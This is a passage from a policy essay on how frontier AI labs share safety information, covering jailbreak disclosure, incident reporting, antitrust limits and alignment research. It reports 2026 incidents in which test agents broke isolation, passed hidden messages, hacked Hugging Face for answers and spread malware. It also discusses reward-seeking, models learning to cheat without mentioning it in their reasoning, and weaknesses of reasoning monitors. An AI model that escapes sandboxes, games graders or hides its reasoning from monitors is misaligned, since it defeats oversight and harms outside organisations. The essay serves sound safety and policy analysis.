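Economists studied this problem when American industries began setting up centres for sharing information on computer security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that firms that share information can get the same protection for less money. But without further incentives, each firm tries to benefit from the others' information while withholding its own.

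Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2 percent chance of leaking an attack prompt, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent with five recipients and 64 percent with 50. So a channel that is safe for six companies may not be safe for a whole industry.

Legal fears add to the delay, because a record of a known flaw could help someone sue the lab later. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so can oblige them to report to a regulator, and it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports. This separation would protect candour about minor faults and near misses, but it would be harder to defend if it let a company tell its competitors about a serious incident without telling the government.

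Labs' contracts can also stop outside researchers from warning other labs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay people who find ways to get weapons-related help from their models, but both require a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's rules forbid disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, so a researcher whose discovery also works on Gemini may not be free to tell Google. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks does let researchers warn other affected companies. Many labs, however, have no good channel for outside reports. When Barton-Cooper told what was then xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he got only an automated reply.

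Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive such reports, grade them, warn every affected lab at once and set a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done much the same for software flaws since 1988. A clearinghouse would save researchers from negotiating with each lab, but its large collection of working attacks would make it a target.

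### Banks and airlines

American financial companies founded their threat-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999, and it now has thousands of members. A bank that spots an attack can report it under its own name or anonymously. Reporting anonymously lets it warn competitors without telling them which bank was attacked. The centre's analysts check the report and pass it on with a label that limits who may see it, from red for named recipients only to clear for the public.

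In 2012 and 2013 attackers repeatedly flooded American banks' websites with traffic, and the banks used FS-ISAC to share details of the attacks. People in the industry said this helped banks that were attacked later. A comparison with banks outside FS-ISAC would be stronger evidence than these accounts.

*Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) provides a better measurement, from a volunteer group that shared lists of malicious websites during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the group's list repeated other sources. Existing systems already covered 58 percent of the sites, but only 25 percent of those that exploited the pandemic itself. The group added the most on its special subject, which supports the Forum's decision to cover a few risks particular to frontier AI. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director told Congress that channels like the Forum's should value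 useful information over volume.

A small channel like the Forum, which has only six companies to draw on, can also depend heavily on one contributor. The amount of data shared through the US government's automatic cyber threat exchange fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing.

Aviation's incident reporting system began after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier the same misunderstanding had nearly led a United Airlines crew into the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots.

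Pilots, controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots didn't trust the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

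The risk of dying on an American airliner fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, but better cockpit warning systems and training also contributed, so incident reports can't account for the whole decline. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, looked for a narrower effect in data from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that seemed harmless.

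Aviation reports usually come from individuals, but the Forum's agreement is between companies, so a researcher who sees a model behave strangely has to persuade managers and lawyers before the lab warns anyone. A neutral host that accepted reports from individual researchers could learn of problems sooner, but the labs would have to agree not to punish those researchers for revealing confidential information.

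### What rivals learned in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several models that it never planned to release. Each running copy of a model, or agent, had its own task and was supposed to work in isolation, but some agents found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. In July, agents stuck on a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
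|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages and reaching the internet | That team, but apparently not the leaders who handled a related outage in July |
| 8 July | OpenAI repairs its systems after the outage | The maker of the affected software, which OpenAI tells about one flaw |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own models | Hugging Face, no later than the next day |
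| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public, including rival labs |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces that Claude entered three organisations' systems | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report | The public |
| 9 September | Anthropic describes a fourth case, from January | The public |

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it learned who was responsible. The dates for OpenAI come mostly from its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That account and OpenAI's July announcement (OpenAI, 2026) describe contact with Hugging Face, the software maker, the owners of other affected services and outside advisers, but neither mentions a private warning to rival labs. OpenAI may have sent one through the Forum, whose exchanges are confidential and cover autonomous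 behaviour, but the first warning that rivals certainly received was the public one.

It was enough to prompt Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, where it found the three break-ins. In one case, Claude uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran, according to *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026). The cause was different from OpenAI's. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected.

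Anthropic's first search missed some records. The company found the fourth case in August while gathering material for METR, then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases. Any other lab that used this partner would have needed to know that immediately.

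If Anthropic had noticed the January case at the time and warned its rivals, OpenAI would have had about four months to check its own tests before its agents first got out. The warning might not have been enough, since OpenAI's agents exploited unknown software flaws rather than a configuration error. But it would at least have given the team that saw the odd behaviour in May a reason to raise the alarm. That team may have seen the behaviour as a harmless near miss, like the ones that airlines failed to learn from.

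Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders still didn't know basic facts, such as what task the models had been working on. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details so the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The full report came out 36 days after the announcement, together with a separate investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research.

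Other labs can use the report's lessons without learning how OpenAI builds its products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the attack were among those 198. Other labs could check their own tests for impossible tasks and train models to stop when they meet one. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Tests without these protections may therefore need stronger isolation than ordinary use does.

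Labs have been more open about some incidents than others. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept another incident quiet. Outside testers provide a partial check. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked real people and organisations during the institute's tests, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to break into government websites, according to *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026).

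### Warnings about copied models

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The main method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The labs have not said how many warnings they have exchanged.

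The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that a model copied through distillation can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that a rival state could use the copied abilities against the United States, and that criminals could use them too if a developer releases the copy openly. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, makes a similar case and argues that the industry's own defences are necessary but insufficient.

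The safety argument is sound, but it doesn't explain how the labs separate authorised from unauthorised distillation. The Forum counts distillation as authorised if a company copies its own model or a licence permits it. Neither condition depends on the copy's safeguards. Toner (2026) told the Senate that people largely accept some distillation by researchers as legitimate, as long as the researchers aren't trying to compete commercially with the model's owner. The safety argument also applies to models that Forum members release themselves, such as Google's Gemma, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

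Sharing these warnings is therefore partly safety work and partly protection of a commercial lead. If a Chinese company copied Claude and added equally good safeguards, most of the safety concern about misuse would disappear, but Anthropic would still lose customers. Labs also find these warnings unusually easy to send, because the sender is the victim and has only weak defences to admit, and every other lab wants to stop the same copying. Their willingness to send them is little evidence that they would report an embarrassing incident as readily.

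The Forum's rules let members use information about threats only for safety and security. A report that someone is extracting a model's hacking skills fits that purpose, but a list of customers who use a model to train a cheaper chatbot doesn't, unless there is some further danger. Labs could handle commercial copying through a separate channel with its own lawyers, so that a dispute over competition doesn't stop them from sharing jailbreaks. Meserole has asked the government for clearer legal guidance on distillation in particular.

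### Who should receive what

| Record | Recipients | Timing | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | Affected labs only, in confidence | Within a day or two | The sender includes only what a recipient needs to reproduce the flaw |
| Classes of weakness | All frontier labs, then the public | At once for labs, and after a fix or fixed deadline for everyone else | The public version leaves out working examples |
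| Severity ratings | Labs and governments, with totals for the public | With each warning | Outsiders check a sample |
| Safeguard-training data | All labs for harmless examples, a neutral host for dangerous ones | Regular updates | Each lab also keeps data of its own, so that their safeguards don't all share one blind spot |
| Misuse reports | Labs that the same person or group may target | Within hours if an attack is under way | The sender removes details of innocent customers |
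| Incident reports | All labs, affected organisations and the authorities, then the public | A short warning within days and a full report within weeks | Independent investigators see the original records |
| Reports of copying | Labs in the Forum if there is a specific danger, and otherwise a separate channel | Within days | Each lab decides for itself whom to serve |

Red-teaming companies can hold some of this material for everyone. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes how often models fail its tests but keeps the test items private, so customers and rivals can use the results without seeing the attacks. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse had a 1.4 percent chance of failing in a single attempt, compared with 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon.

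The first warning about an incident can be just as brief. In late May OpenAI could have told other labs that agents in supposedly isolated tests were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, and advised them to check their own systems. That would have taken two sentences and revealed nothing about how to build a better model. But someone on the team that saw the incident would have needed permission to send the warning.

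## Oversight methods and alignment training

Labs can learn what to look for from each other's incident reports, but better ways to train or supervise models might prevent the incidents. Labs find these methods harder to share, because a method that makes a model do what people intend often makes it a better product too. For example, the training method behind today's chatbots started as alignment research.

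### How an alignment method became a product

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which then competed for talent but had little to sell, developed the method together in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Paul Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that the scores predicted people's choices:

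probability of preferring A to B = exp(a) / [exp(a) + exp(b)]

Here a and b are the two clips' scores, and exp is the exponential function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. The robot's control system then trained to get high scores and learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Making 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

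In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model it was already selling. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI hired about 40 people to write good answers for the model to imitate and to rank the answers it produced. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the rankings and used that model's scores to train GPT-3 further, producing InstructGPT.

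Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The test prompts came from OpenAI's paying service, so the result also gave the company commercially useful information. For these users, alignment training improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, came out in November 2022.

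OpenAI became less open over the same period. In 2020 it released the human comparisons from a project on summarising text. In 2022 it explained InstructGPT's training in detail but kept the comparisons private. In March 2023 it left the training method and how it built the dataset out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. Commercial success probably contributed to the change, but OpenAI may also have kept InstructGPT's data private because it included customers' prompts.

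Anthropic released a large set of comparisons in 2022. Meta described the training of its Llama 2 model at length in 2023 but did not release the million or more comparisons it had collected. Although the data became private, the general method stayed public throughout, and Delaney and colleagues later counted more company papers on human feedback than on any other area of safety.

The method is now a standard example of a capability externality, and it is the one Bucknall and colleagues use. In 2017 a lab could have pooled it at almost no commercial cost, but by 2022 a working version was worth a great deal. A lab that shares early oversight research today may also be giving away a future product.

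### How training shapes motives

Labs now train models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more common. A model that gets good scores for its code may have learned to write good code or to work out what the grader checks. Researchers call the second habit reward-seeking. It is hard to spot because both kinds of model can behave identically until what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants.

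*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such a difference artificially. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. In the first case, a model that follows its developers would keep the promise, while a reward-seeker would break it.

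The team tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. On 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided with the grader more often on average, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than others. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may suspect it is being tested. In one transcript, a model said it would follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that.

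OpenAI gave Apollo unusual access for this study, including unfinished versions of o3 and their private reasoning. It also allowed publication of an unflattering result about its training. This probably did OpenAI little commercial harm, since o3 was more than a year old by July 2026 and customers had never used the unfinished versions. Apollo contributed a method that any lab can apply to its own models.

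The access mattered, because open models may not show the same effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a student on an alignment course, tried to reproduce the study on Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developer publishes versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, so the result doesn't refute the finding about o3. But outsiders who could study only open models might have concluded that there was little to worry about.

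Theorists are trying to predict when reward-seeking will appear. Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts are guesses at what the grader will reward, and these succeed 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for its other attempts. Guesses then make up 13 percent of the successes. If each round of training copies the mix of attempts among the previous round's successes, guesses make up about two thirds of all attempts after ten rounds, although nobody intended to teach the habit.

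Variety in training may strengthen this pressure, because thinking about the grader can help on every kind of task, while a trick suited to one kind is useless on others. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores this idea with a simple mathematical model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it takes over, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

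Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, offers a general framework for measuring these pressures, tested on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training using the same computing power favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Four of the authors work at Apollo, and one each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A note attributes the project's broader views on AI risk to the Apollo authors alone, which makes it easier for employees of rival companies to work together without committing their employers to a position.

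Every lab that uses reinforcement learning could benefit from a theory of reward-seeking, and nobody can sell one to customers. The theory has some commercial value, though, because it could also help labs instil the habits they want in their models. Sharing it would reveal little, but testing it thoroughly may require a lab's real training tasks, which the lab would want to keep private. A reasonable compromise is for an outside group to study older models and versions of them saved partway through training.

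### Warnings about training practices

Many models now reason in writing before they answer. In this text, called the chain of thought, they sometimes state openly that they are about to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one OpenAI model read another's reasoning and found that this could catch cheating far better than watching its actions alone. The monitor did not have to be the stronger model. But when they trained a model not to think about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it.

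Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

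If the amount of cheating also grew by 26 percent, every 100 cases at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A team that measured only how often the model wrote about cheating would have thought cheating was declining. The run was small and did not contribute to a product. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

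Google disclosed little that a competitor could use. Rivals learned that a grader in one of its runs had received the model's reasoning, but not how Google builds its graders or training tasks. The main downside for Google was embarrassment. Any other lab can now check whether its own graders receive text that they should not penalise, which may take an engineer an afternoon.

Publishing a safety warning can also reveal how a lab trains its models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied why Google DeepMind's Gemini became confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Gemini had learned partly by imitating answers from another model, known as the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different model's removed both faults, but deleting those prompts from the training data did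 not. Labs that rely on filtering out bad examples need to know this. Rivals also learned that Google trains Gemini with a teacher model, but the practice is common enough that they gained little.

Warning a rival about a failed experiment could save the rival money, so a lab has some commercial reason to stay silent. That reason is weaker for a mistake that makes models deceptive, because an accident at one lab would hurt the others. Labs can usually describe such a mistake without sharing the code, data or exact settings.

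### Keeping reasoning readable

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and several outside groups published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint warning that labs could lose the ability to read their models' reasoning. The paper attributes part of this ability to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word, and it has to write down an intermediate result to send it back to the early layers for more work. On sufficiently hard tasks, models therefore have to put some of their reasoning into text, and they usually use ordinary language because they learned from human writing. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, though they don't have to.

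Developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning in several ways. Long training that rewards only correct answers may cause the reasoning text to drift from readable English. Penalizing the reasoning can teach a model to hide things, as it did at Google. Even training that rewards attractive final answers may change the reasoning, because the same network produces both. New designs could also let a model reason at length in its internal numbers without writing anything.

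The labs disclosed almost nothing about their own systems in this paper. Its authors wrote as individuals, but they included senior figures such as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg, who publicly supported advice that could restrict their companies' training. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them before releasing the model. If readability falls during training, for example, a lab might use an earlier version of the model.

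A lab that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to give up some performance. Suppose that five labs could each earn $100 million more by abandoning readable reasoning. Each lab that does so adds $250 million in expected damage from accidents, of which it bears $30 million, each of the other four labs bears $20 million, and the public bears $140 million. A lab therefore gains $70 million by abandoning readable reasoning, whatever the others do. But if all five do it, each earns $100 million and bears $110 million in expected damage, so they would all be better off with an agreement to keep reasoning readable.

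The labs' interests can also differ from the public's. If the damage to each rival were $15 million instead of $20 million, each of the five labs would end up $10 million ahead if they all abandoned readable reasoning. They would then have no reason to agree to preserve it, although the public would still be much worse off. Only a regulator, or customers who insist on readable reasoning, could change the outcome.

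The pressure may already be having an effect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

An agreement would also be hard to enforce because labs can't see how their rivals train models and would have to rely on tests of the finished models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides an easy-to-run test, a published prompt that any capable language model can use to rate how clear and complete a piece of reasoning is. Other tests measure how well a model can control what its reasoning shows. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on one of these than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not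 yet exist.

However, labs that train for a good score could produce clear reasoning that leaves out the cheating. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may omit the relevant information, the reasoning may include it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion even when the information is stated plainly. The paper's training method is meant to make the reasoning a better guide to what the model will do. It helped models whether or not their reasoning had become less useful to monitors, but further training might undo the gains.

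If the method holds up, sharing it would reduce the incentive to defect. In the five-lab example, suppose the method let a lab keep its models' reasoning readable and still earn $80 million of the extra $100 million. Abandoning readability would then earn the lab only $20 million more but cost it $30 million in expected damage, so each lab would keep the reasoning readable even without an agreement.

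Korbak and colleagues warn against a permanent commitment to today's form of reasoning. A strict ban would rule out some ways of training the reasoning directly that might make models much safer. Labs could instead commit to testing how readable the reasoning is before and after any such change, and to publishing the results. This would also carry less legal risk than an agreement among competitors not to use a technology.

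Labs can share some monitors more easily than others. A general monitoring program has little commercial value on its own, though publishing its exact rules could help attackers evade it. The raw reasoning that monitors read is much more sensitive. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's full reasoning from users in 2024, since a rival could train its own model on the text. A neutral host could run each lab's monitors on other labs' private reasoning and return only the error rates.

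### Supervising work that people cannot check

Human feedback works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A person who can't follow a long proof may prefer a confident wrong answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed having two models debate while a person judges, on the theory that a flaw is easier to spot once someone points it out. In 2023 another OpenAI team studied the problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but below GPT-4's full ability.

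AI auditors can also search a model for hidden faults. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one of Anthropic's small models, Haiku 4.5, to investigate models in which they had planted secret behaviours. Their first attempts failed because the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and included many models with nothing to find. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

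Anthropic released the paper and code, so other labs can train similar auditors without repeating the early failures. The results are weaker evidence about real audits, where nobody has planted the fault and there is no known answer to check against.

Early research on these methods is easy to pool because it rarely works well enough to sell. A working method would be harder to pool. Labs struggle to train models on tasks such as long research projects partly because they can't reliably grade the results. A trustworthy grader for such work would make models safer, but it would also let a lab train a more capable product. Rivals would want it for both reasons, and the lab that owned it might keep it private to protect its commercial advantage. Labs therefore risk less by sharing theory, test problems and failed approaches than by sharing a finished grader.

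### Training recipes and their data

Labs publish the aims of their training more readily than the data they use to achieve them. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both companies have released them for anyone to reuse. A rival that adopted every rule in these documents might still not know how to train a model to follow them.

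When a lab publishes a method without its training data, other labs may not get the method's full benefit. In 2026 OpenAI reported that training a model on realistic scenarios about traits such as truthfulness improved its behaviour on several alignment benchmarks, but it did not release the training data or environments. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built substitutes and reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough and that newer models had less room to improve.

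AI may make such recipes harder to keep secret. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the experiment in which Anthropic had Claude train other models to correct faults such as deception. Each copy of Claude read the literature, chose a method and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, then tried to improve the result. Claude's best methods beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. Claude's best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A rival with similar agents might soon rediscover a secret recipe for correcting such faults. The agents succeeded on problems that public benchmarks can measure, so recipes for supervising work that nobody can check may stay secret for longer.

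A complete recipe still does badly on all three tests, but labs could release a few parts on their own, such as scenarios for teaching a model to admit mistakes.

### The case against secrecy

If a lab found a method that reliably kept powerful models under control, many people would consider withholding it indefensible. A rival's uncontrolled model could harm people everywhere, including the lab's own staff and customers. Volvo set a precedent in car safety when it introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use its patent, although it could have kept the belt as a selling point or charged for it.

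Profit doesn't fully explain whether a lab shares a method. To study a worst case, Askell and colleagues assumed that AI companies care only about profit, but they did not believe this. They warned that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because companies that expect one another to act selfishly have less reason to cooperate. A lab's leaders may share a method because they think it is right, even when secrecy would make more commercial sense.

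A lab could still have reasons to hesitate before sharing an alignment method. No test can yet prove that a method will work on much more powerful models, whereas Volvo could test a seat belt in a crash. If a lab shared a method that seemed to work but didn't, rivals might become overconfident and release models sooner. A method that makes a model obey its developer would also help a developer with bad intentions. These are good reasons to test a method and limit who receives it, but they don't justify withholding it for commercial advantage.

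OpenAI has come close to promising to share its safety research. Its 2018 charter commits it to driving the broad adoption of research that makes advanced AI safe. When it created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, it said it planned to "share the fruits of this effort broadly" and wanted to help make other companies' models safe. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Neither the charter nor the 2023 statement defines which methods it covers or sets a deadline, so outsiders would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its word. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for some of the company's highest priorities, but Cheng noted in November 2026 that it set none for alignment.

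A stronger promise would need a clear trigger, such as a lab relying on an alignment method to argue that a model is safe to release. Labs increasingly publish these arguments, and a lab that relies on a method in one has already decided that the method works well enough to protect the public. The lab could promise to explain the method to other frontier labs within, say, 90 days, in enough detail for them to test it on their own models. It could keep its customer data and product code private, and an independent reviewer could approve a delay if the method would help someone misuse AI.

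| Kind of work | Can a lab keep the benefit? | Who else gains? | What does sharing reveal? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of how training shapes motives | Very little | All labs that use reinforcement learning | Little, unless tests require current models | Pool openly, and give outside groups access to older models |
| Warnings about harmful practices | Very little, apart from a rival's wasted effort | All labs, and the public | A mistake and the outline of a training method | Share quickly, without code or data |
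| Monitoring of written reasoning | Little for tests and basic monitors, much for the reasoning itself | All labs, but attackers could study the exact rules | A great deal if it includes raw reasoning | Pool the tests and methods that preserve readability, and compare monitors through a neutral host |
| Supervision of work people cannot check | Little now, but possibly a great deal once it works | All labs, whose models could also become more capable | Little for theory, more for a finished grader | Pool early research, and agree now on when to share a working method |
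| Full training recipes and data | Most of it, though perhaps not for long | Mainly rivals' products | Nearly everything about how the lab trains | Keep private, except for selected safety scenarios and methods that a lab relies on to justify a release |

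## What antitrust law allows

Labs that want to share a test or warn each other about a training mistake must also follow antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. The law allows most joint research on alignment but is much stricter when competitors discuss what they will release and when. In September 2026 the heads of several labs began publicly discussing the pace of AI development, and within a week four of their customers had sued.

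### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. This means a court doesn't ask whether the agreement did any harm or whether the companies had a good reason for it. Executives who make such agreements can go to prison.

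Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The defendants can respond that the agreement also helped competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, usually because they can't prove harm.

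Courts usually judge joint research under the rule of reason because it can produce knowledge that no member would pay for alone, while the members still compete on their products. Two labs that write a deception test together can still release any model they like at any price. The German carmakers broke antitrust law because they agreed on how well their cars would clean exhaust, which was a decision about the product.

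### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, two years after American computer companies founded the research consortium MCC. Felstead recounts that supporters argued the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. Such a venture can include theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing, and the collection and exchange of research information, which covers most of what labs might do together on alignment.

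The Act does not protect agreements that limit what members produce or sell. It also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing, unless the research reasonably requires them. In general, members can't stop one another from doing other research either, so the Act would not protect a pool's rule against members running tougher tests of their own.

Members of a joint venture don't need permission to start. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they can send a notice to the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The notice names the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives, and the government publishes a summary in the Federal Register. The venture has 90 days to report any change in membership. The notice can be quite general, so labs would not have to reveal their findings.

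Notification reduces what the members must pay if they lose a lawsuit. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case normally collect three times their losses, but against a notified venture they can collect only their actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. This limit covers only the activities described in the notice. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous claim may have to pay the labs' legal costs. Courts apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture whether or not its members filed a notice.

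A 2004 amendment extended the limit on damages to organisations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part in those organisations. The amendment therefore wouldn't protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the standards body they are planning.

### Advice from the agencies

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" where the agencies would not normally object. A research collaboration qualified if at least three independent groups outside it had the means and motive to do similar work. A project between two labs might have met that condition, but a pool that included every frontier lab would have left few comparable groups outside.

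The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, voted against the withdrawal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reported that the agencies had since opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and that several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work. As of early December 2026, the agencies don't appear to have issued a replacement.

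Labs can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe a plan in detail before carrying it out, and the department either says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan or declines to say. In 2000 it cleared a proposal by an electric power research group to exchange information about cybersecurity. In 2020 it cleared some joint responses to COVID-19 in about a week, and it also allowed six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. The FTC gives similar advice through advisory opinions.

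A favourable letter doesn't bind courts, state governments or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. The department also publishes the request and its reply, so a lab would have to describe its plan in terms it was willing to let rivals read. That would be easier for a new testing programme than for an urgent warning about a jailbreak.

### Europe's exemption for joint research

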